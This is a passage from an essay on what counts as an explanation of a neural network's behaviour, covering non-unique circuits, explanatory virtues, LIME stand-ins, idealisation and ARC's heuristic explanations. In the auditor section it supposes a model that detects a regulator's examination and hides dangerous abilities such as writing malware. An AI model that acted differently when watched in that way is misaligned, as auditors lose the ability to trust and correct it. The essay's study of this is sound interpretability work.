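If we count a neuron as on only when it reaches 2, A detects that only the left input is 1, B detects that only the right input is 1, and the output is an OR of the two. If we instead count a neuron as on when it reaches 1, A switches off when only the right input is 1, B switches off when only the left input is 1, and the output is 1 unless both neurons are on. Both readings give the right output for all four inputs, but they differ in which input pattern each neuron detects.

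An intervention can distinguish the two readings. If we run the network on (0, 0) and replace A's value with the 0 it has on (0, 1), neither neuron exceeds 1, so the output stays at 0. The OR reading predicts this, but the other reading wrongly predicts a 1, because A has switched off.

Méloux and colleagues used interventions in their other search and still found too many explanations. This time they started with algorithms. For a network of this depth, there are 56 ways to build exclusive-or from AND, OR and NOT gates, and they tried two. They searched for groups of neurons that matched an algorithm's steps under interchange interventions, and found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm. These mappings only sort activations into zeros and ones, so they are far simpler than the maps that Sutter and colleagues used to match any network to any algorithm. Banning complicated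 maps is therefore not enough to leave a single explanation.

Méloux and colleagues consider most of these 45,702 explanations incompatible, but the explanations probably disagree less than the total suggests. Two circuits count as different even if their only difference is one connection that has no effect on the answer.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one reading of its circuits. The circuit figures are underestimates because the researchers skipped circuits that kept most of the network.

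Training a network on more tasks can reduce the number of explanations that fit each one. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell significantly as they added gates, up to four, but not measurably after that. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, so they may have fewer explanations for each than their size would suggest, though nobody has shown that they have only one.

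Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search all of it, so they searched its last few layers and found 3,209 working circuits. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these. This shows that a more realistic task doesn't remove the problem, but the part they searched was tiny, with three neurons in each hidden layer.

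### Different circuits in language models

Two good circuits for the same task are enough to show that neither is unique. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports two for the task of naming the person who receives something. Both got every answer right, but they shared only 4.1% of their combined parts.

However, two different circuits can come from the same mechanism. Suppose a neuron adds up its signals and fires if the total is at least 2, and three connections each bring it a signal of 1. A program looks for the circuit by removing connections that aren't needed. It can remove any one of the three, but then it has to keep the other two. Depending on which connection it tries first, it will report one of three circuits, each missing a connection that the network used, even though the mechanism is the same in every case.

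*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* presents evidence of something similar in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and the first five again. The model had to continue with the target. The researchers made one set of prompts from each of four bands of words, from rare to common, and a fifth set from all the bands together. For each set in each model, they extracted three circuits, 75 in all, using a program that removes a connection whenever doing so barely changes the output.

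In the largest model, nearly all the variation between the circuits for copying words came from something other than word frequency. Circuits from different frequency bands had on average only 37% of their combined connections in common, which at first suggested that the models copied rare and common words differently. But circuits from the same band had only 39% in common.

The researchers then checked whether the circuits did different things. Connections found for only one set of prompts helped with the other sets 81% to 97% as much as with their own. In the four larger models, the connections found for at least three of the five sets accounted for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also copied the residual stream from the end of one prompt into a run on a prompt from another band. At the best layer, the larger models then gave the first prompt's target at least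 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

These results would mean little if the method could not detect two mechanisms, so the researchers trained small models to copy a word after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. In six models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts. The method found circuits that overlapped by 79% within a rule and only 21% between rules, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

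So the different circuits in the Pythia models are probably not different mechanisms, at least at the level of whole components and the connections between them. The method ignores differences inside a component and doesn't record at which words a connection matters. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave broadly similar results.

The strictness of the test also affects how many circuits pass. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component that belongs to a circuit, instead of only the connections in the circuit. This looser test raised the accuracy of the connections common to all five sets by 22 to 85 percentage points. A circuit can therefore look sufficient because of connections that are not part of the explanation.

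Similar circuits can also contain different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes a single circuit that contained the mechanisms for two tasks and performed about as well as separate circuits. It also found that circuits for variants of the same task could work poorly on each other's examples. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components are similar even for unrelated tasks, and ablating one task's circuit harms performance on another task about as much as ablating that other task's own circuit. Comparing the components of circuits is therefore a poor way to count mechanisms, whether or not the components match.

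### When twelve neurons are more than enough

The same question arises about groups of neurons. In an example from Cammarata's essay on clean neurons, a model answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but removing a particular group of 18 neurons changes its answer to "Simba". Yavuz asked how many of the neurons in such a group are needed in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), using groups of 12 in three smaller models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B.

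One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. To answer "Scar", a model presumably first has to work out that the main character is Simba. Yavuz patched in the activations that 12 chosen neurons had when the model was asked only for the main character. On questions like this, the patch made Qwen prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 10 of 11 cases, Llama in 10 of 11 and Gemma in 8 of 10. Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect.

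A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. For the question about Scar, the smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had 4 neurons in Qwen, 8 in Llama and 7 in Gemma. In Qwen, the whole group changed the answer to 10 questions, and for 3 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it as well. The same was true for 7 of 10 questions in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

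Simple arithmetic could explain this result, even though it sounds like strong evidence for several mechanisms. Yavuz found that the neurons' effects roughly add up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the right answer's lead by 1 point. If the lead is 3, any 4 neurons are enough to reverse it, and 12 neurons contain three separate groups of 4. If the lead is 7 and the neurons work in the same way, it takes 8 to reverse it, and 12 neurons can't contain two separate groups of 8.

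The results fit this pattern. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's lead was small and in 4 of the 13 where it was large, although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data. The study covers only small models and chosen groups of neurons, so we can't infer from it how many complete circuits there are.

A better test can sometimes distinguish between explanations that fit the same result. In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%. The neurons might have carried information about the particular capital or given every answer the same boost, and either would explain the drop. Yavuz then replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, and the lead barely changed. The activations were almost the same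 whatever the question, so the neurons probably weren't carrying information about any particular capital.

### Backups and parallel routes

Networks can also contain routes that really are separate. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recounts that McGrath and others described the hydra effect in 2023. When they ablated important attention units in a language model, other units increased their contribution and made up for part of the loss. Wang and others had found similar backups in the circuit for naming the right person.

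A backup that does nothing in an ordinary run is not part of the explanation of that run's output, just as Billy's rock, which never hit the bottle, is not part of the explanation of why the bottle broke. If a model gets 91 for 27 + 64 by estimating, and would consult a stored answer only if the estimating part failed, then the answer is explained by the model's estimating rather than remembering.

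Parallel routes are different because they all operate at once. Dutta and others found several in Llama 2, where separate pathways produce the answer simultaneously, each drawing on a different part of the text, such as the question or the worked examples before it. If a model both estimates a sum and recalls it, and both routes push towards 91, then "it estimated" and "it remembered" are both true, but "it only estimated" is false. If either route would have been enough by itself, the answer is overdetermined.

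Some explanations that seem to conflict are therefore compatible, because the network is redundant. The 85 exclusive-or circuits all exist in the network together, and more than one can be sufficient. They conflict when someone claims that one of them is how the network computes exclusive-or and means that the others are not. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* presents evidence for two sources of variation, noise in the extraction and the existence of several minimal circuits, but does not claim to show that the Pythia models have independent routes. Showing that would take ablations aimed at several circuits.

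### Which virtues point to the truth?

When explanations really conflict but pass the same tests, researchers need another way to choose between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) begin *Evaluating Explanations* with a case where two research teams offered inconsistent mechanisms for what appeared to be the same model. They propose choosing by explanatory virtues, which they define as properties that reliably indicate truth, as opposed to properties researchers happen to like. They draw their list of virtues from several traditions in the philosophy of science, but it is unclear whether every property on it meets their definition.

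| Property | Meaning | Is it a sign of truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Makes the known data probable | Yes, but rivals can tie |
| Fruitfulness | Makes new data probable | Yes, and a better one |
| Consistency | Contains no contradiction | Only its absence is telling |
| Falsifiability | Makes predictions that could fail | No, but it makes testing possible |
| Precision | Would narrow down the data, if true | No |
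| Unification | Would connect many data, if true | No |
| Simplicity | Has few parts or a short description | Sometimes |
| Being hard to vary | Gets worse with any small change | To some extent |
| Lawfulness | Appeals to general laws | Only if the laws hold |

The second column follows Ayonrinde and Jaburi, but they would answer yes in every row of the third, at least when other things are equal.

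Fruitfulness is a better test than accuracy because nobody can tailor an explanation to data they haven't seen. For example, flexible alignment maps fitted the Pythia models very well but did badly on sentences with new names. But fruitfulness can decide between rival explanations only if they make different predictions, and the 85 exclusive-or circuits agree on every possible input.

Lipton would call a precise explanation lovely. "The model adds by carrying" is more precise than "the model adds somehow", but it can't be more probable, because every model that adds by carrying also adds somehow. A precise explanation deserves more credit than a vague one only after it passes a test, and it deserves it then because it was more likely to fail.

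Unification is trickier, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi pair it with a related property, co-explanation, that does count as evidence. For two observations, co-explanation is

log [ P(both | E) / ( P(first | E) × P(second | E) ) ]

where E is the explanation. Suppose E implies that a model will get two sums both right or both wrong, with equal chances. Each right answer then has a probability of 1/2. Together they also have a probability of 1/2, rather than the 1/4 they would have if they were unconnected. If both answers turn out right, E gets credit for a factor of 2. Unification is the average of this quantity over the data we should expect if E were true. A false explanation can have as much of it as a true one.

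A network may also not be unified. The model that Lindsey and colleagues studied used two routes to get from "Dallas" to "Austin", so an explanation with only one route would have been less accurate, even though it was more unified.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that simplicity is hard to define, and they distinguish three versions of it: the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can give different results. "The model has a table of all 8,100 two-digit sums" mentions only one thing, the table. Writing the table out takes 8,100 lines, but a program of a few lines could generate it by adding the numbers.

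Preferring simpler explanations is reasonable when an explanation has many adjustable parts and little data behind it, because such an explanation can fit by accident. But when a network is redundant, preferring small circuits means preferring incomplete ones. In the example with three connections, the smallest sufficient circuit always leaves out a connection that the network used. Méloux and colleagues also found that they couldn't use simplicity to single out one explanation in their networks, and they ask whether anyone should reject an entirely different candidate because it has one more neuron.

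The idea that explanations should be hard to vary comes from the physicist David Deutsch. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as hard to vary if no small edit would increase

log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k(E) measures its complexity. This catches a real fault. Sutter and colleagues could train their maps to find a carry worth 7 as easily as one worth 10, so finding one worth 10 was not impressive. But the definition asks only for a local peak, and a landscape can have many. Two quite different explanations may both get worse with every small edit.

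There are few general laws of trained networks to appeal to. A model may also have stored the answer to one sum, in which case the true explanation of that answer is an isolated fact.

### How current methods score

Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge four methods by these standards. Clustering a model's inputs or activations gives simple, testable explanations, but it doesn't describe a causal process. Sparse autoencoders do well on accuracy and simplicity. Measuring their simplicity by description length instead of the number of active units also helps make their explanations unique. However, researchers can keep adding units with little justification, and some units hardly affect what the model does. Circuits give causal explanations that can be refuted, but researchers tend to study them one at a time and seldom relate them to each other or to general principles.

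They find compact proofs the most promising method. It evaluates explanations that come from elsewhere. A program uses the explanation to prove that the model will get at least a certain share of answers right, and a good explanation should make the guarantee stronger or the proof shorter. For example, checking a model on every two-digit sum takes 8,100 steps. If the model adds digit by digit and carries, it might be enough to check 262 cases: 100 pairs of last digits, and 81 pairs of first digits, each with and without a carry. The proof would also have to establish that nothing else in the network interferes, which should be difficult if the explanation is false.

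Preferring explanations that lead to short proofs is a much better use of simplicity than preferring whichever explanation is shorter, because the proof's shortness has to come from facts about the network. This may still leave more than one explanation, since two different accounts could each lead to a short proof. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees this way for much larger models.

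### Is there one explanation to find?

Researchers who look for a tie-breaker assume that one explanation is the right one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend this assumption in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They hold that the structures a trained network has learned already contain an explanation of its behaviour, which they call the ur-explanation, and that the researcher's job is to extract it. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation step by step, so that the activations it predicts at each layer are close to the real ones.

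Their argument adapts a well-known defence of science, which holds that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories weren't roughly true:

1. Trained networks make very accurate predictions about data they have never seen.
2. This would be a miracle if nothing inside them corresponded to real patterns in the world.
3. So networks contain something like theories of those patterns.

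They then apply the same reasoning to the researcher. If an explanation correctly predicts a network's activations layer by layer, and interventions confirm its account of what those activations represent, it would be a miracle for the explanation to be far from the ur-explanation. They conclude that ur-explanations are well defined and unique.

The argument gives a good reason to think there is structure to find, but a weak reason to think only one description of that structure is correct. In the exclusive-or network, thousands of explanations predicted the output perfectly, so it was no miracle that any particular explanation did. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that their standard is stricter. Cutting parts out of a network usually changes the activations in what remains, so many of the 85 circuits might fail to match the original layer by layer. The reply is fair, and Méloux and colleagues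 also suggest stricter standards, under which an explanation would have to account for all the network's states and justify whatever it leaves out.

If we follow this to its end, though, only the complete record of the calculation is certain to match every activation. Each output has exactly one such record, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that it is not a good explanation. Anyone who shortens it has to choose what to leave out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends on what the listener already understands and wants to do, and they quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". It is therefore hard to see how any explanation other than the full record could be unique.

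Méloux and colleagues are open to the view that there need not be a single explanation. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need to choose between explanations of it.

Some explanations that pass today's tests may still be better than others. The reading of neuron A that failed the intervention was wrong, and it would have been wrong even if nobody had tried the intervention. The network performs one definite calculation, and an account of it can be false even if several others are true.

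When several candidates survive, it is safest to assert what they have in common, which may not include any particular parts. In the example of the neuron that needs a signal of 2, no connection belongs to all three circuits. In the largest Pythia model, the connections common to all five sets of prompts recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* therefore recommends extracting a circuit at least three times and keeping the connections that appear in most of the results. Candidates can also share a method but place it in different parts of the model. If every surviving explanation of the answer 91 includes an estimate, but each places it in different neurons, a researcher can say with some confidence that the model estimated, but not which neurons it used.

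## Simplified explanations and explanations for a purpose

Any explanation shorter than the full record of a network's calculation leaves things out, and many explanations also contain false claims. Explaining a network with a simpler stand-in always introduces falsehoods, because the stand-in performs a different calculation. Critics think this disqualifies stand-ins as explanations, but defenders point out that physicists also use false simplifications, such as frictionless planes, to explain things.

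### How to fit a stand-in

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), fits a new stand-in for each output instead of imitating the whole network at once. For a verdict on a piece of text, it works like this:

1. The program makes many variations of the text by deleting words at random.
2. It runs the original model on each variation.
3. It fits a linear model to the results. This gives each word a number of points and adds up the points for the words that are present. Variations closer to the original text count for more.

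In symbols, the stand-in is the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where z is a variation, f(z) is the original model's score for it, π(z) is its closeness to the original text, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The penalty might rule out any stand-in that uses more than ten words, for example.

Suppose a model scores film reviews from 0 (unfavourable) to 1 (favourable), and someone wants to know why it gave 0.8 to the review "not bad". There are only four versions of this review to try.

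| Words present | Original model | Stand-in for close variations | Stand-in for all four equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| bad | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| not | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| neither | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.3 |

The first stand-in leaves out the empty review because it is furthest from the original. It starts at −0.3 and adds 0.7 for "not" and 0.4 for "bad". The second starts at 0.3, adds 0.3 for "not", and adds nothing for "bad". So the explanation depends on which variations count as close to the original.

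The first stand-in correctly predicts that deleting "bad" from this review would lower its score by 0.4. But it would be wrong to conclude that the model treats "bad" as a compliment, since the word by itself scores 0.1. Ribeiro and colleagues require a stand-in to match the original model only near the case being explained. They accept that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful without completely describing the model.

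### The rationalisation objection

The main objection to stand-ins is that they only rationalise, which means giving a reasonable-sounding account after the event. It goes like this:

1. A stand-in reaches its outputs by a different calculation from the original model's.
2. An explanation of an output has to describe how the original model produced it.
3. So a stand-in does not explain the output, and merely rationalises it.

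Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that "explanations must be wrong." If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, she argues, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and people can't trust any given explanation without knowing whether it is one of the wrong ones.

Even close agreement wouldn't satisfy her, because a stand-in can use different information from the original. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a stand-in could predict the scores fairly well from race alone. Its explanation would then be that someone got a high score because they are black, which is false of the original model.

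Rudin thinks this happened with COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict arrests. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. She would call approximations like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations. For important decisions, she would use models that people can understand directly. A model with three rules about age and past crimes is about as accurate as COMPAS.

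This is good advice where such a model exists, though nobody has one that can replace a large language model. But the argument that explanations must be wrong shows only that a simple stand-in for a complicated model will be wrong somewhere. Some of what people learn from the stand-in can still be true. For example, "Deleting 'bad' would lower the score by 0.4" is true of the original model, and anyone can check it by running the model again without that word.

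The first premise of the objection is true by design, so the dispute is about the second. If describing how the model produced an output means describing every step, only the full record would count as an explanation. But a stand-in that calculates differently might still explain the output if the description only has to identify correctly what made the difference.

### Frictionless planes and Dutch farms

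The philosopher Will Fleisher defends stand-ins by comparing them with idealisations, the deliberate falsehoods that scientists use in their models. As Knoks and Raleigh explain in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, Fleisher thinks people understand an output if they grasp the causal patterns behind it and can use that information. A scientific model can help them do this without being completely accurate, and he sees no reason in principle why LIME could not do the same.

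Physics students learn to explain how a block slides down a ramp by ignoring friction. On a 30-degree ramp, this gives an acceleration of 4.9 metres per second squared, which is nearly right if the block and ramp are made of ice, but a rubber block on a concrete ramp may not move at all. The comparison with science therefore shows that a false explanation can be good, but it doesn't show that LIME's explanations are good.

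Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, looks for the difference between a helpful falsehood and a deceptive one. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that gas particles never interact, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions have almost no effect on how pressure, volume and temperature are related. She contrasts this with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later removed the assumption.

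Sullivan adopts Strevens's rule that an idealisation should distort only what makes no difference. What makes a difference depends on the question, so we might call a falsehood harmless if it concerns only factors that make no difference to what someone is asking about. The gas law passes this test and the nitrogen model fails it.

Worded this way, the false explanation about race also passes the test. If the model doesn't use race, race makes no difference to its scores, so the falsehood concerns only a factor that makes no difference. The problem is that the explanation presents race as the factor that made the difference. A better test is whether correcting the falsehood would change the answer to the question.

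| Falsehood | Question | Would correcting it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Gas particles never interact | Why does a balloon swell as it rises? | Hardly at all |
| Nitrogen from roads stops after 5 km | How much pollution comes from roads? | Yes |
| The review model adds up points for words | What if this review had lacked "bad"? | No |
| The review model adds up points for words | What would it give an empty review? | Yes |
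| The model raised the score because of race | Why did this person get a high score? | Yes |

The same false claim about the review model is harmless for one question and misleading for another, so no one can call a simplified stand-in for the model a good idealisation without saying what the stand-in is for.

The revised test is also harder to apply to networks than to gases. Physicists can add terms for the interactions between particles and see their contribution shrink. Knoks and Raleigh point out that people who simplify a physical process usually know what they are leaving out. People don't know how a network turns input into output, so they can't easily tell what a stand-in omits or when the omission will matter.

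This difficulty is less serious for questions about inputs, because researchers can try the relevant changes on the original model. It is more serious for questions about the network's internal workings, because a LIME stand-in has no parts that correspond to the network's. Sullivan finds that the leading methods for scoring input features often fail as idealisations in practice. She cites tests in which the best method agreed with the original model only about 85% of the time, and an attack that hid the most important feature from both LIME and SHAP.

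People also need to know where an explanation stops being accurate. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, defends stand-ins on the condition that users track where these depart from the truth, but offers no way to measure how much departure is too much. If users don't know where an explanation is inaccurate, a developer can mislead them unintentionally. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, attributes deceptive explanations to technical limits and human biases as well as malice. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues warn that people trust explanations too readily, which leaves them vulnerable even to explanations that follow best practice.

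### Reasons that justify and reasons that move

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) object to stand-ins by distinguishing normative reasons, such as the fall in child obesity that the Chancellor's tax would bring, from motivating reasons, such as her wish to help her husband's company. They argue that stand-ins are presented as giving motivating reasons but give, at most, normative ones.

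In their example, a system puts a patient called Tom low in the queue for a kidney. Suppose the explanation from LIME's stand-in model is his age. If the system didn't rank him low because of his age, Tom has not received the motivating reason he expected. He may not have received a good normative reason either, because LIME fits the stand-in closely to the system's outputs, not to what would be fair to Tom.

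One of their supporting arguments seems weak. LIME would give two loan applicants, Steve and Stacey, different accounts of the same model, because a straight line can follow a curve at one point but not everywhere. They regard this as a sign of rationalisation, but the decisions about Steve and Stacey may really have depended on different factors. A small raise might matter a great deal for someone just below an income limit and not at all for someone far above it.

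Babic and colleagues would prefer people to justify a system's decisions rather than have programs explain them. They compare this to the work of an appeal judge, who may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, favours the police, but who reviews only whether the stated reasons are sound. Someone justifying Tom's place in the queue would likewise consider how badly he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how other patients would fare. They think people can trust a system without an explanation if it is reliable and its decisions are justifiable, much as people trust paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it works.

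This is a sensible way to decide whether a decision was acceptable, but we still need to ask what produced the decision. Babic and colleagues say that we may want Tom's race to play no part in the decision. We can't learn whether it did from reasons in favour of his place in the queue. They also admit that evidence of a bribe would matter to the appeal judge, and a bribe matters because of what it shows about the trial judge's motivating reason.

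### Beliefs and goals

People usually explain one another's decisions by citing beliefs and goals. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, thinks that similar explanations are often good enough for machines' decisions. If a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know its reasons, such as that it wanted to protect local parks and believed the ban would do so. They don't ask what happened in the councillors' brains. Zerilli argues that when a machine takes over a decision from a person, we should start by holding it to the same standard of explanation.

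The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for explaining a system's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and goals. The easiest way to predict a chess program's moves, for example, is to assume that it wants to win, knows the rules, and will choose one of the best moves available. Calculating the flow of electrons would be more accurate but far too much work.

Zerilli argues that a brief explanation that predicts what the system will do is often enough for judging whether a decision was justified. Suppose a parole model "believes" that offenders are high risk if they are over 21 and their offence rates above 8 on a ten-point scale, and that all others are low risk. We can then predict that it will rate an 18-year-old with an offence rated 7 as low risk, and we can criticise the belief. Zerilli's clearest example is an image classifier that took snow in the background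 as a sign that an animal was a wolf rather than a husky. Once people know this, they can see that its classification was badly founded.

But a false explanation can meet both conditions. The lender's model used only the applicant's district, yet "The model believed her income was too low" is brief and predicts 95% of its decisions. Zerilli accepts that citing race to explain a model that doesn't use it would be somewhat misleading, but he thinks the explanation would still be valuable if it predicted the scores. It would help someone who wanted to predict them, but a defendant contesting her score would be worse off, because she would prepare a case against the use of race when she should be challenging how the model uses her criminal record.

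Zerilli means that something in the interpretation of a machine plays the part that a belief plays in the interpretation of a person, not that machines literally have beliefs. He thinks it doesn't matter what, if anything, inside the machine corresponds to that thing. This view is reasonable if the goal is prediction, but it matters whether the description is true or only convenient when the goal is to explain an output.

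"It took snow as a sign of a wolf" could be a claim about how the classifier's verdicts depend on the picture. Researchers can test this by adding snow behind a husky and removing it from behind a wolf. If the verdicts change, the claim is true, whatever the network is like inside. A claim that the network has an inner state amounting to a belief about snow needs more evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes work by the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who require that the system use such a state, so that the state causes behaviour appropriate to its content. Herrmann and Levinstein add that states can meet the requirements for belief to different degrees, so there may be no sharp line between states that are beliefs and states that are not.

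A description can also be true of a system in general and false of one output. Suppose a chess program moves its queen away from a bishop. "It believed the queen was in danger" predicts the move, and would be a fair description of the program in most positions, where it searches through possible replies. But if the program copied this move from a stored table of openings, the description is convenient but false, because the program never checked whether anything threatened the queen.

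Goals are harder to attribute to many systems. A thermostat at least keeps a room at a set temperature despite disturbances. Zerilli concedes that a parole model's goal of assigning risk scores is trivial by comparison, since the model just reproduces the kind of response it learned in training. Saying that the model "wanted" to assign a score adds very little to saying that it assigned one.

### What the explanation is for

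Pragmatists judge an explanation by what someone needs it for. Van Fraassen argued in 1980 that the context of a why-question settles both the foil and what kind of answer is relevant. In a story he told, the length of a tower's shadow explains the tower's height, unlike in the flagpole example. The builder had made the tower just tall enough for its shadow to reach a certain terrace at sunset, so someone who asks why the tower is that tall may be asking about the builder's plan.

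Páez takes a different pragmatic approach in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020). According to Knoks and Raleigh, Páez agrees with the critics that explanations have to be true, and concludes that opaque networks can't be explained in the traditional sense. But he thinks a false stand-in can still give people understanding, just as an engineer can use Newton's physics, which is strictly false, to understand why a bridge collapsed. On this view, people should aim for understanding and stop worrying about whether they have an explanation.

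We can test the pragmatist view on three people with different purposes. An applicant who was refused a loan wants to know what she could change to get it. A list of changes that would reverse the decision is enough for her, and she doesn't need to hear about neurons. But the list has to be true of the model, or she may end up like the applicant who found a better-paid job and was refused again.

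An engineer wants to know whether a model is fit for use. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that distinguished texts about Christianity from texts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training texts. 99% of those texts were about atheism. This explanation was enough to show that the data were faulty, even though LIME doesn't describe the model's calculation. An engineer who wanted to fix the fault by editing the network's weights would need to know where in the network it was.

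A safety auditor has the most demanding purpose, which is to learn what the model will do when nobody is examining it. Williams and colleagues imagine a circuit that detects when a regulator is examining the model and then hides dangerous abilities, such as writing malware. During the audit, the model refuses every request for malware. The explanation "it refuses because the request is harmful" would fit all the results, and so would a stand-in model fitted to them. But to predict what the model will do outside the audit, the auditor needs an explanation that mentions the detection.

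In all three cases the purpose affects which explanation is best, but a false one could do harm. Sometimes, though, a false explanation serves a purpose very well. If the lender wants to stop the applicant from complaining, a plausible lie could be ideal. This is a problem for the view, which a pragmatist might hold, that true explanations are valuable only because false ones tend to let people down.

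*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes judging explanations by how much they improve people's decisions. It reanalyses an experiment in which people decided, with an AI system's help, whether hotel reviews were deceptive. All three kinds of explanation improved their decisions. In a second experiment, where people judged whether texts were favourable, the explanations added little to what people could work out for themselves. These measurements are useful, but they count correct judgements about the texts, so an explanation could score well by drawing attention to a suspicious phrase that the AI system had ignored.

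Oh describes a similar case in medicine. Researchers trained models to recognise type 2 diabetes from images of the pancreas and used several methods to highlight what influenced the models' predictions. The results led them to measure the tissue, and they found that clusters of hormone-producing cells lay closer to fat cells in patients with diabetes. Because this discovery rests on the measurements, it would still hold even if the highlighting had misrepresented how the models worked.

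The best reply is that a person's purpose determines which question they are asking, but how the system works determines which answer is true. "Is this review deceptive?" and "Why did the AI system call it deceptive?" are different questions, and something that helps people answer the first may be a false answer to the second. Knoks and Raleigh report the philosopher Durán's related point that different audiences may need different information, but that this doesn't affect what makes something an explanation. The lender's lie serves the lender, but it is a false answer to the applicant's question rather than an answer to a different one.

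Van Fraassen's tower fits this reply, because the context can make the builder's plan relevant but can't make it true that he had one. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen put no limit on what a context could make relevant, so that a believer in astrology could count the positions of the planets as explaining someone's death. The reply needs such a limit. An answer to a question about what produced a network's output has to cite something that the output depended on.

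Pragmatists still have a good deal to contribute. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for spotting fake reviews, warns against both faithful explanations that nobody can use and friendly ones that have little connection to the model. Williams and colleagues argue that the best way to divide a network into parts depends on the researchers' purpose, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. The purpose also determines how much error is acceptable. An applicant might not mind if the lender's stated income limit is wrong by £10, but whether the error is £10 or £10,000 depends on the model.

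## Defining explanation mathematically, without a human judge

The applicant, the engineer and the auditor would all read their explanations themselves. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on making AI systems do what people intend, is instead looking for explanations that a computer program would process. It therefore wants a mathematical definition of explanation that doesn't depend on human understanding.

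One reason to define explanation without a human judge is that people may be unable to understand the parts of a network that matter most. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a 2025 post by Eric Neyman, argues that it isn't safe to assume they can. Another reason is that computers could then search for explanations. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* points out that once a program can score explanations, finding a good one is a well-defined search problem, which the methods that train networks might solve. A score that relied on human readers would also bring back the problem of the thousand teachers, who preferred the explanation that described carrying, regardless of what the model had done.

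The plan has three tasks:

1. Define explanation mathematically.
2. Find explanations of a model's important behaviour.
3. Check whether a particular output occurred because of the usual explanation.

### Proofs and best guesses

A proof is an obvious candidate for the definition, because a computer can check it without human judgement. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others tried this in 2024, in the work on compact proofs that Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour. They trained a small network to find the largest of several numbers, then wrote several proofs that it gets at least a certain share of cases right. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the result as a trade-off between a proof's length and the strength of its guarantee. A proof that checks every possible input gives the best guarantee but is very long, while a proof that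 the network is right at least 0% of the time is very short but useless. In between, proofs that use more of the network's structure give a better guarantee for their length.

ARC supported this work, but it doesn't expect proofs to succeed with large networks, because a proof has to allow for every way the parts might interact. Suppose the right answer leads by 30 points, and 100 other parts of the network each add or subtract 1 point. A proof has to allow for all 100 subtracting at once, which would wipe out the lead, unless it can show that this won't happen. If the parts are unrelated, though, their total will usually be within 10 points of zero and will overturn the lead only about once in a thousand cases.

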